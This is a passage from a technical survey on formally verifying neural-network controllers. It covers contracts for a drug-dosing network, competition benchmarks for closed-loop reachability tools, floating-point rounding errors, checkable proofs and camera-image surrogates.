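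Vehicle makes contracts easier to state, but it cannot verify anything that Marabou cannot. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so Vehicle's compiler rejects a contract like the one for cruise control and reports which part is nonlinear. Teuber and colleagues consider this a serious limit for realistic physical systems. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle to three more proof assistants, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the crosswind example in all three and in Agda.

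### An antibiotic dose

A contract can be linear even when the plant is nonlinear. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear contract for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the patient. The safety property is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

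Their model treats the body as a single container. After a dose D, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V·(k_a − k_e)) · (exp(−k_e·t) − exp(−k_a·t)),

where k_a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, k_e the rate at which it clears it, and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The two rates must differ, or the formula divides by zero.

The concentration is positive, as it should be. If k_a is larger than k_e, the fraction and the bracket are both positive, the latter because exp(−k_e·t) decays more slowly. If k_a is smaller, both are negative and their product is still positive. The text of *Vancomycert* swaps these two cases, but the specification in its appendix has them right. The specification needs the distinction because the exponentials are generally irrational, and Vehicle has to replace them with rounded values. The rounding must never make the concentration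 too low, so its direction depends on the signs.

The concentration rises, peaks and then falls. Setting its rate of change to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e).

At that moment, k_a·exp(−k_a·t*) equals k_e·exp(−k_e·t*). Substituting this into the formula reduces the peak to (D/V)·exp(−k_e·t*) and removes the two sign cases. Sirman and colleagues need both cases because they keep the longer form.

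Suppose the blood already contains a concentration c when the network chooses a dose f(c). What is there will only fall, and the new dose adds at most its peak. The contract is therefore

c + (f(c)/V)·exp(−k_e·t*) ≤ C_safe whenever 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe.

For a given patient, k_a, k_e and V are fixed, so the exponential is a constant. With made-up rates of k_a = 1 and k_e = 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and the contract is c + 0.774·f(c)/V ≤ C_safe. This is linear in the concentration and the dose, as Marabou requires, and all the nonlinear reasoning is in the proof about the body.

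### Why the doses must be far apart

The argument relies on the assumption that the amount already in the blood will only fall. This is true only if every earlier dose has passed its peak, so doses must be at least t* apart.

The same made-up rates show what happens otherwise. Suppose the limit is 1 and the first dose is just large enough to peak at 1. An hour later, the concentration is only 0.77 and still rising. The contract allows a second dose that would peak at 0.23 by itself. If the network gives that dose, the total rises above 1.2, and the patient receives an overdose even though the network met its contract both times. Sirman and colleagues use an interval of 12 hours.

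If the doses are far enough apart, the proof is by induction on the number of doses. Before the newest dose, the total is within the limit by the induction hypothesis. After that dose, the older doses contribute no more than they did at the time of the network's reading, so the contract guarantees that the total stays within the limit. Rocq, a proof assistant with a large library for real analysis, checks the proof for any number of doses and any constants that satisfy the stated conditions.

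The Rocq proof assumes, as axioms exported from Vehicle, that the network meets the contract and never orders a negative dose. Rocq does not check these axioms, so an error in Marabou or in the export could invalidate the result.

### What the dosing proof covers

The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Besides the concentration, it takes the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs. The contract doesn't restrict these four directly. Marabou has to prove that the contract holds for every combination of their values within set ranges, such as temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, so the infection can get better or worse within those ranges without affecting the proof. The proof doesn't cover a patient whose fever goes above 40 °C.

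The property that Marabou checked differs slightly from the contract above. Marabou does not handle the strict inequalities that come from negating "at most", so Sirman and colleagues wrote the conditions with "less than" instead. The output must then be strictly positive, which they ensure by adding a small offset. But the contract permits no dose at c = C_safe, so they require the dose to be below a tiny threshold whenever the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and they count anything below the threshold as zero. The proof therefore applies to a device that withholds doses below the threshold.

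Sirman and colleagues trained a network to imitate a simple dosing rule on 50 simulated patients. They report that it passed the verification, but they give no running times and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. Meeting the contract does not show that a network treats patients well, since a controller that never gives vancomycin also meets it.

The model is simple too. It has one compartment, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several, and it assumes that the device knows the current concentration exactly. It describes a dose taken by mouth, whereas doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. It also keeps the rates constant, although failing kidneys would clear the drug more slowly. A cruder contract could make the proof less sensitive to changes in the rates. The exponential is always below 1, so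 c + f(c)/V ≤ C_safe is enough for any rates, provided the doses are still at least t* apart. In the example with made-up rates, this would make the largest permitted dose 23% smaller.

The theorem also has a more surprising gap. It adds up the concentrations from the controller's doses but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. The initial concentration affects the first dose and is not used after that. As stated, the theorem therefore applies only to patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood. This looks easy to fix. If the body has already absorbed the drug present at the start, its concentration only falls, so the induction would still hold with one more decreasing term.

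### Who finds the invariant

The main objection to contracts is that somebody has to think of the invariant and prove that it works, whereas reachability tools need only the plant, the controller and the set of unsafe states. Daggitt and colleagues say in *Vehicle* that finding the right property usually takes deep domain expertise, and Sirman and colleagues expect the time involved to deter companies that have no safety-critical property to verify.

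The safety proof is needed once for each kind of system instead of once for each network. The aircraft study took its envelope from the literature, and the dosing proof should work for other oral drugs once the constants are changed. Where no invariant is known, an engineer can try to learn one from data, as Abate (2025) does with neural certificates in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*.

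Writing the proof has also become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, the proof assistant that Sirman and colleagues used. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, which Claude wrote in 11 days with little human help. An induction over drug doses is a much smaller task than either of these.

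Other groups still rely more on people. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete program for ordinary PC processors, from a project that combines AI models with expert guidance. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as still too expensive for most production software, even though language models were speeding up the work.

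AI can probably help find invariants as well as prove them. Programs with loops generally need invariants, so Claude must have found many for the libraries. But those were invariants of software, and none of these projects involved a neural controller acting on a physical plant. The libraries also came with an exact description of what to prove. The compiled code is what runs, and Claude's task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), was to show that it exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

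Somebody has to write the equations for a patient or an aircraft and decide what counts as safe. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and choosing assumptions. The missing initial concentration in *Vancomycert* is a good example. Rocq accepted the induction because the theorem is true as written. To notice the omission, someone had to compare the formula for the total with what is actually in a patient's blood.

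## Which way of reusing the verifier proves more

The approaches differ on two questions. The first is whether to combine the network with the plant through two tools that exchange bounds, inside the verifier, or inside a control tool that also handles the network. The second is whether a proof over a bounded horizon is enough, or whether a certificate or a contract is worth the extra work. Most of the published evidence concerns the first question.

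### The 2026 competition

The main shared test is ARCH-COMP, the annual friendly competition for closed-loop tools. Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools attempted its 12 benchmarks in 2026. CORA represents the network and the plant with the same kind of set, while CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax each use one method for the network and another for the plant. No tool that puts the plant inside the verifier took part.

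The plants have 2 to 12 state variables, and the properties cover periods of 0.4 to 40 seconds. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Several benchmarks come with more than one controller or starting condition, which makes 23 problems in all. The table gives times in seconds for 11 of them. CORA and CROWN-Reach both settled the other 12.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
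|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude Control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
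| Airplane (property is false) | 12 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227, smaller start set | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved 14 properties and refuted seven. JuliaReach proved 11 and refuted four, and immrax gave verdicts on six problems. CORA's cart-pole proof covers a start set only 40% as wide in each dimension as the benchmark's. On the problems as stated, CROWN-Reach is therefore ahead by one problem, the double pendulum.

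Using a single representation for network and plant therefore made almost no difference to which properties the two leading tools could prove. It made a large difference to the time they took, but neither approach was always faster. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, about a hundred times as long as CORA. On the standard navigation controller, CROWN-Reach was three times as fast as CORA. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's property only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide.

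How a controller is trained can matter more than which tool verifies it. Both navigation controllers steer the same robot past the same obstacle, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller 181 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times as fast.

Two benchmarks remain open. The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps, and the pole must end up within a thousandth of a radian of upright. In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear limit for the failures, but loose reachable sets probably contribute too. CORA's reachable set grew out of control although the simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach succeeded once its developers halved the range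 of starting velocities.

### Why the organisers do not rank the tools

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) report the previous year's results, on the same benchmarks and hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, took part that year, and the four that returned in 2026 gave the same verdict on every problem they had attempted in 2025. The largest change was that JuliaReach became faster. Its time on the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers reworked the underlying software libraries. Between 2024 and 2025, the returning tools had gained only one proof, by CORA. Either the methods have stopped improving or the benchmarks no longer measure their progress. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks and richer plants for future editions.

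The organisers say they want to show the range of existing tools, and that their choice of benchmarks involved compromises that may favour some of them. The results also call for caution because the tools did not all solve the same problems. For example, immrax assumes that controllers act continuously, and under that assumption the single pendulum's controller violates its property. The other three tools proved the property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. (immrax's results for Attitude Control are inconsistent, since its table lists the property as falsified but the text beside it describes a successful proof.) JuliaReach modelled the disturbance in Unicycle as an unknown constant, so its seven-second proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run.

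The times are not strictly comparable either. Each team tuned its own tool, often separately for each benchmark, and the times exclude this tuning. The tools are also written in different programming languages. All of them ran on one server whose listed hardware includes no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one.

### CLIPPER's comparison

CLIPPER, which puts the plant inside the verifier, has not entered the competition. Its developers, Akinwande and colleagues, ran their own comparison on 12 problems from the 2025 suite. They converted the plants to discrete time with Euler steps, and every tool analysed these discrete-time versions. CORA and immrax have a discrete-time mode, but CROWN-Reach does not, so the researchers modified its source code.

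They counted a problem as solved if a tool computed usable reachable sets, even when the property was false. Four of the 12 properties were false, and on those a tool only had to compute the sets. The table separates the two kinds of result. (OVERTVerify is the implementation of OVERT.)

| Tool | Where it combines network and plant | Solved, of 12 | True properties proved, of 8 | Sets computed for false properties, of 4 |
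|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | in the verifier | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | in a control tool | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| immrax | between two methods | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | in a mixed-integer program | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | in a mixed-integer program | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| CROWN-Reach | between two tools | 4 | 1 | 3 |

CLIPPER proved one more property than CORA, Attitude Control. Its lead over the older mixed-integer tools is more convincing. Those tools handle only piecewise-linear activations, so they could not attempt most of the suite, and CLIPPER was at least 3.5 times as fast on every problem they could attempt.

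The control tools' low scores are harder to interpret. In the competition, which used the original continuous plants, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved seven of the eight properties that are true here, all except docking. CORA's failures on Attitude Control and Airplane seem more likely to come from the discretised plants, or from CORA's settings for them, than from the size of the plant and the network. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CORA's computation grows too quickly with that size, but in the competition it proved Attitude Control in five seconds and the 12-variable quadrotor in 33.

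Akinwande and colleagues checked their settings against each tool's own competition scripts, found that they had been running CORA with one default configuration, and repeated its runs. CORA's verdicts stayed the same, though its sets became tighter. On cruise control, CORA's own setting crashed, so they had to use a less precise one. CORA then took 60 seconds, compared with three in the competition, although the machines were different.

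Discretisation also changed some of the answers. Three of the four properties that are false in discrete time, two for TORA and one for the single pendulum, are true of the continuous plants, according to the proofs in the competition. A score on one suite therefore cannot be used as a score on the other. CLIPPER proved the most properties of any tool in discrete time, but nobody has shown that it proves more than CORA or CROWN-Reach when they are run as their developers intended.

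### Three problems in detail

CLIPPER's best result is on the Airplane benchmark. The plant has 12 state variables, and six of them can start anywhere between 0 and 1. CLIPPER enclosed 20 steps of its motion in 15 seconds. immrax took 61 seconds and produced a tighter set, while CORA and the modified CROWN-Reach failed. But the safety property is false, and deciding that does not require the full reachable set. In the competition, three tools refuted the property in under seven seconds by finding one run that violates it and rigorously enclosing that run.

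On Unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, because CLIPPER uses boxes, which cannot rotate as the car turns. CLIPPER was still about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly, so replacing the mixed-integer program with linear bound propagation was a large improvement.

No tool proved the property for the discretised quadrotor. In the competition, CORA proved the continuous version quickly using polynomial sets, CROWN-Reach proved it slowly using splitting, and JuliaReach's sets were too loose to prove it. The quadrotor's network is small, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, so the difficulty comes mainly from the plant and the wide range of starting states. These conditions should suit a control tool.

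Akinwande and colleagues point out that the suite's small controllers favour control tools. The verifier should have the advantage on a large network, but their only test on one, the image-based braking system, took 120 hours on a graphics processor and did not include the control tools, so it cannot show whether the verifier does better.

The best-supported conclusion is still Everett's, from a much smaller test, that keeping the link between state and action makes the bounds far tighter. On current evidence, it matters less which program keeps that link. For small networks and strongly nonlinear plants, CORA is at least as good a choice as any verifier-based tool, but it is not yet known whether this is true for large networks.

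### Bounded and unbounded proofs

All of these results hold only up to a finite time horizon. A certificate or a contract has no such limit, but it requires more from its users.

| Method | What a successful proof guarantees | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | every run from the start set stays safe, or reaches its goal, within the horizon | the plant, the start set, the property and the tool's settings |
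| Certificate | every run that starts in the certified region stays safe or approaches the target, for all time | the plant, a form for the certificate and usually a controller that they can retrain |
| Contract | every network that meets the contract keeps the system safe for all time, within stated limits | the plant, an invariant and a proof that the contract preserves it |

Whether a bounded proof is enough depends on the task. An encounter between two aircraft ends, so a long enough horizon can cover all of it. Cruise control has no natural end, and the competition's benchmark covers only the five seconds after the car ahead begins to brake. A reachability tool can extend the proof to all later times if a later reachable set fits inside an earlier one, as happened with the cart, but the competition does not require this.

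Unbounded proofs also have to cover more states. A certificate's inequality must hold throughout a region, whereas a reachability tool examines only an enclosure of the states that runs can visit. This may be why Yang and colleagues needed 8.9 hours for a quadrotor with eight variables, while CORA followed one with 12 variables for five seconds of flight in about half a minute. (The models, controllers and properties differ, so the times illustrate the difference without measuring it.)

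The closest thing to a direct comparison uses plants without neural networks. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*, the report on another category of the same competition. One benchmark is a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, in which one concentration must stay below a limit until time 20. Four reachability tools proved this for three sizes of start set, taking from 0.7 seconds to 30 minutes. PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barrier certificates, proved that the concentration stays below the limit for all time. It took 4.4 seconds, whatever the size of the start set. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved the limit holds for only the first 0.1 time units, in about 13 seconds.

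KeYmaera X did far better on a chemical reaction with three concentrations:

x′ = −αx + βyz, y′ = αx − βyz − γy², z′ = γy².

The task was to bound the total x + y + z at time 40. Adding the three equations cancels every term on the right, so the total never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 0.2 seconds, for all time and all values of the constants. The reachability tools took between 25 seconds and 1.8 hours for each setting of the constants, and showed only that the total lies in a narrow range. But they also bounded the individual concentrations, which the symbolic proof does not.

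A third benchmark, a pair of coupled oscillators, reversed the order. JuliaReach proved it safe up to time 7 in 0.4 seconds. PRoTECT took 338 seconds to find a certificate for the same period, and numerical errors left that certificate valid only to within 10⁻⁷. An unbounded method is evidently very fast when there is a simple invariant that its language can express. PRoTECT could not handle the traffic benchmark because it accepts only polynomial plants and the car's equations contain a cosine.

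### Why there is no shared benchmark

EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), a collection of abstracts from the competition's workshop, lists neural control and theorem proving as separate categories. The theorem provers run in three modes: fully automatic, with hints from a person, or checking a proof scripted by a person. The mode shows how much human help each result needed, which is not recorded in the neural category. The neural category uses a fixed controller, although most certificate methods train the controller and the certificate together. Some of its properties require the system to reach a goal by a given time, which an ordinary barrier certificate cannot express.

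The cersyve benchmark supplies a finished certificate, so it tests checking a certificate, not finding one. *BarrierBench* (2026) tests the search on 100 dynamical systems, using a language model to propose barrier certificates and an SMT solver to check them. *BarrierBench* was built to evaluate that search, not to compare certificates with reachability proofs.

Even results on the same task are hard to compare. The cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues assumes that the car ahead drives at constant speed. In the competition's version, the car ahead brakes, the controller is a different network, and the required gap grows with the following car's speed, so neither proof implies the other.

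### An experiment that would settle it

To test how best to connect the analysis of the network to that of the plant, researchers could keep the bounding engine and the plant enclosure fixed and vary only the information passed between them. One version would pass intervals, another would pass linear bounds, and a third would bound the whole unrolled graph. Everett's test compared the first two on a small linear plant. A new test should use nonlinear, continuous-time plants and vary the sizes of the plant and the network separately, with networks ranging from a few hundred neurons to image-sized controllers. CORA's developers could run their tool on the same problems to show whether its advantage on difficult plants disappears as the network grows.

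Cruise control would be a good first test for comparing the methods over different time horizons, since researchers have already applied both reachability and contracts to it. Each team would receive the same plant, controller, start set and unsafe set, and would try to prove safety for 5 seconds, for 50 seconds and for all time. Certificate methods could also enter a second track that allows retraining. The organisers would record computing time and the hours people spent on settings, invariants and proofs. They would then replace the network with a retrained one and ask for the proofs again. They could measure how useful the invariant is by counting the retrainings needed before a contract takes less total time than repeated reachability analyses.

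## Whether the proof holds for the system that runs

A "verified" verdict applies to a mathematical model of the system. The real system rounds numbers, keeps moving between control steps and reads its state from imperfect sensors. The verifier may also have bugs. Some ways of reusing a verifier are more exposed to these problems than others.

### Rounded numbers

Most verifiers assume that a network computes exactly, but computers round after almost every operation because they use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around one million are 1/16 apart, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.3 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0.3125.

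Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make verifiers' verdicts wrong in practice. They gave an efficient method of searching for inputs to a trained network that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

Rounding can break other properties too. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use because it takes less computation than the sigmoid, never decreases as x increases. But Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.000003. A proof that larger inputs give larger outputs may therefore not hold for the program, even if it is correct for the exact function.

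The result also depends on the order of operations, which can differ between processors. Slides from the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) give an example. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ changes nothing, so (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, but (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2. Even a verifier that rounds its intervals outward can miss this difference. If it adds in the second order, nothing needs rounding, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2 and excludes the result of the first order. In February 2026, Continental announced a verifier that accounts for the order of operations but has not yet published it.

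An attacker could exploit such differences. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit, so a network that contains it can behave well on the verifier's computer and badly on the vehicle's.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

One might hope that a cautious verifier leaves enough slack to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that computes with exact fractions. It certifies an image if

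m > L·ε,

where m is the gap between the top score and a rival score, ε is the tolerance, and L limits how fast the gap can change as the image changes. Since L is usually an overestimate, the check has slack.

Murray still found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original networks, but only at tolerances of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual tolerances. Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those the search found a permitted change that altered the label. For a similarly modified network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,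 the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Rounding is therefore a minor problem for these ordinary networks but a serious one for networks from an untrusted source, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the two kinds of network.

Murray's remedy requires m to exceed L·ε by an extra amount that bounds how far rounding can move the scores at any input within the tolerance. On five of six networks, this reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46% to 19%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 33%. The comparison tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks tested.

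Both tools kept all their certificates for 64-bit networks and certified nothing for 16-bit networks. A control network with a few hundred neurons can probably run in 64-bit arithmetic, so switching to it is the easiest remedy for many of the systems in earlier sections.

Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. It certifies only robustness, and only for networks whose activations, such as ReLU, involve no rounding. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, nnenum, NNV and CORA all assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. These tools produced many of the closed-loop results described so far.

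A closed-loop proof can treat rounding as one more disturbance. Suppose rounding changes the cart controller's output by at most δ. The linear bounds gave |x + N(x)| ≤ 0.75 and the contract allows 1, so the proof still holds for any δ up to 0.25. The Lyapunov function V(x) = x² still decreases wherever |x| > 2δ, so that proof may fail only in a tiny neighbourhood of the mark.

Rounding error needs more care when a controller chooses between separate actions, such as aircraft advisories. If a verifier rules out an advisory by a margin smaller than the rounding error, the aircraft's computer may still choose it. The analysis should treat both advisories as possible unless the margin is larger than the error.

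### Wrong verdicts

The verification competition shows how often tools make mistakes, but it cannot catch all of them because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A wrong "verified" is therefore penalised only if a competitor finds a counterexample, and otherwise scores the same as a correct answer.

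Deciding whether a counterexample is valid is also difficult. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples a small tolerance. For example, the cart's network never outputs more than 0.5 on [−1, 1], but with a tolerance of one millionth on the input, x = −1.000001 is permitted and gives 0.5000005. One tool could then prove the 0.5 bound and another refute it, and both would count as correct.

Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that answered "verified". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference run also involves rounding and borderline cases could give different results on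 another system.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers more directly, using 26 networks with 206 counterexamples planted in advance. It trains each network to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and robust answers almost everywhere else. The search for counterexamples that verifiers usually run first tends to miss the planted inputs, so the verifier has to rely on its bounds. Any "verified" verdict on a problem with a planted counterexample is wrong, whatever other tools report. The 2025 competition included this benchmark.

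Some tools also test themselves. ACT, which entered in 2026, runs networks on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. A result outside those bounds reveals a bug, but passing the test does not show that the tool has none.

### Proofs that another program can check

A better safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues added this to Marabou. As Komendantskaya describes it, a proof consists of the tree of cases that Marabou considered and, for each case, an application of the Farkas lemma. According to this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multiples of them add up to an obvious contradiction.

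For example, to prove that N(x) ≤ 0.6 on [−1, 1], Marabou would search for an x with N(x) ≥ 0.6 (a slightly stronger check) and split the search into two cases at zero. N(x) = −x/2 in both cases.

- If x ≥ 0, a counterexample needs −x/2 ≥ 0.6. Adding half of x ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 0.6.
- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, it again needs −x/2 ≥ 0.6. Adding half of x ≥ −1 gives 0 ≥ 0.1.

The proof only has to record the split and the multipliers. Finding them may take hours of searching, but checking them takes simple arithmetic.

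The first checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so users had to trust it as much as any other program. Desmartin and colleagues later wrote one in the theorem prover Imandra, which computes with exact numbers, and proved the checker correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification.

The proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier learned during its search but that the final proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to verification time, which seems acceptable where the proof matters.

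*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work in another way. Its method first verifies the property on a simpler network that over-approximates the original, meaning that its behaviour includes everything the original can do. Any verifier can do this step, even one that produces no proofs. The method writes a proof only after this step succeeds. One part of the proof shows that the simpler network satisfies the property, and the other shows that it over-approximates the original.

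The alternative is to prove the verifier correct. According to Komendantskaya, this is close to infeasible for a mature tool, but it can work for single components. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) proves the correctness of the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that splits up the input region. The program uses floating-point numbers, but the proof uses real numbers because automated reasoning about floating-point arithmetic was too slow. The program also relies on an unverified sorting function from the NumPy library.

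Checked proofs do not remove the rounding problem. The certifier that produced Murray's false certificates had been proved correct, but the theorem was about a network that computes without rounding.

Checkable proofs are most useful for contracts. A theorem prover has already checked the argument about the plant, so a checked proof of the network query would remove the need to trust the verifier, though the software that links the two proofs would still need checking. A reachability analysis calls the verifier at every step, and even if each call produced a proof, the reachability tool's own calculations would remain unchecked.

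### Between control steps

Bak and Tran's safety proof for the rounded version of ACAS Xu covers only the moments when the system issues an advisory, not the time between them. Two aircraft that meet head-on, each flying at 1,000 feet per second, close at 2,000 feet per second. They pass through the danger zone, which has a 500-foot radius, in half a second, so a check made once per second can miss the whole event.

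Reachability tools that enclose the system's whole motion cover every moment, as do contracts proved in differential dynamic logic. Methods that put a discrete-time plant inside the verifier cover only the control steps, unless the user separately proves that the system stays safe between them.

Shortening the time steps leaves less room for something important to happen between them, but it can make verification harder. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* analyses the braking system by dividing distance and speed into cells and rounding every reachable set up to whole cells. An almost stationary car about 60 metres from an obstacle moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds. That can take it from the edge of its 60-centimetre cell into the next one, so the analysis has to include all of the next cell in the reachable set. After enough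 steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the car has barely moved. When the analysis rounded after every step, it could not prove any state safe.

The proof is easier when the controller makes fewer decisions per second, but braking gets slightly worse, and a designer who wants a proof has a reason to accept that. At 20 decisions per second, 38.7% of the cells remained undecided even when the analysis unrolled three steps at a time. That share fell to 7.4% at 10 decisions per second and 3.5% at 5. The number of cells that simulation showed to be unsafe rose by 1.7% at 10 decisions per second and 4.4% at 5.

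ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same pattern for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway at 5 metres per second. The table shows the share of starting states from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

| How often the controller acts | Share of states verified |
|---|---|
| once per second | 90% |
| 2 times per second | 89% |
| 10 times per second | 76% |
| 100 times per second | 0% |
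| continuously | 84% |

For the last row, they replaced the network with the linear approximations and error margins described earlier. The reachability tool CORA can then follow the aircraft under continuous control without analysing each decision separately. Each approximation is valid only in a limited region, so the method also checks that the aircraft stays in that region throughout the step. If the aircraft might leave, the method enlarges the region and tries again.

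The 84% is not yet a complete proof, because the verifiers could not confirm most of the margins it relies on. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated these margins from the data points used to fit each linear function. In the cells where the verifiers did reach a result, a few margins were about 5% too small. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, but the verifiers could not confirm most of the new margins either.

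Real controllers do not act continuously either, and this can make a stable system unstable. Suppose the cart's controller sets its speed to −3x. Under continuous control, the cart moves to the mark from any starting point. If the controller instead reads the position once a second and holds the speed until the next reading, the next position is x − 3x = −2x. The cart's distance from the mark doubles every second, and it soon leaves the track. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues add that real control periods also fluctuate slightly, and leave this case to future work.

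### A learned stand-in for the camera

All the contracts, certificates and reachable sets described so far need a known relation between the plant's state and the network's input. No such relation is known when the input is a camera image. The image of a runway depends on the aircraft's position and heading, but also on light, weather and marks on the ground, so nobody can write down the set of all images that the camera could take from a given position.

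The usual approach, as in the braking system, is to replace the camera with a network that generates images from the state and a few extra inputs, which represent everything else in the scene.

For the taxiing aircraft, Cai, Fan and Bak used two extra inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8. They considered starting positions up to 10 metres from the centre line and headings up to 10 degrees away from its direction. The computed set of possible states shrank until it stopped changing after 26 seconds, so under this model the aircraft stays near the centre line at every later control step. The final set covered 240 cells, compared with 661 for an earlier method that bounded the commands separately from the motion.

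The braking system has a larger network. With a controller that contains transformer layers, the analysis proved 5,707 of 10,000 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided. Simulation showed that the remaining cells were unsafe.

These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the chosen limits, but they do not show that the real camera's images are among them. The generator may be unable to produce a shadow or a skid mark that was missing from the training data. For the braking system, each of the four extra inputs could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01, so the proof may cover very little variation in the images at each distance. Cai, Fan and Bak state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

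The verified taxiing system also models the camera only indirectly. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain that researchers reduced the colour images to 8 × 16 grey pixels and replaced the original generator, which imitated the camera, with a smaller network that imitates the generator.

Such an analysis would still be useful before a test drive, because a failure in the model can point to a failure on the road.

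### Sensor error as a box around the true state

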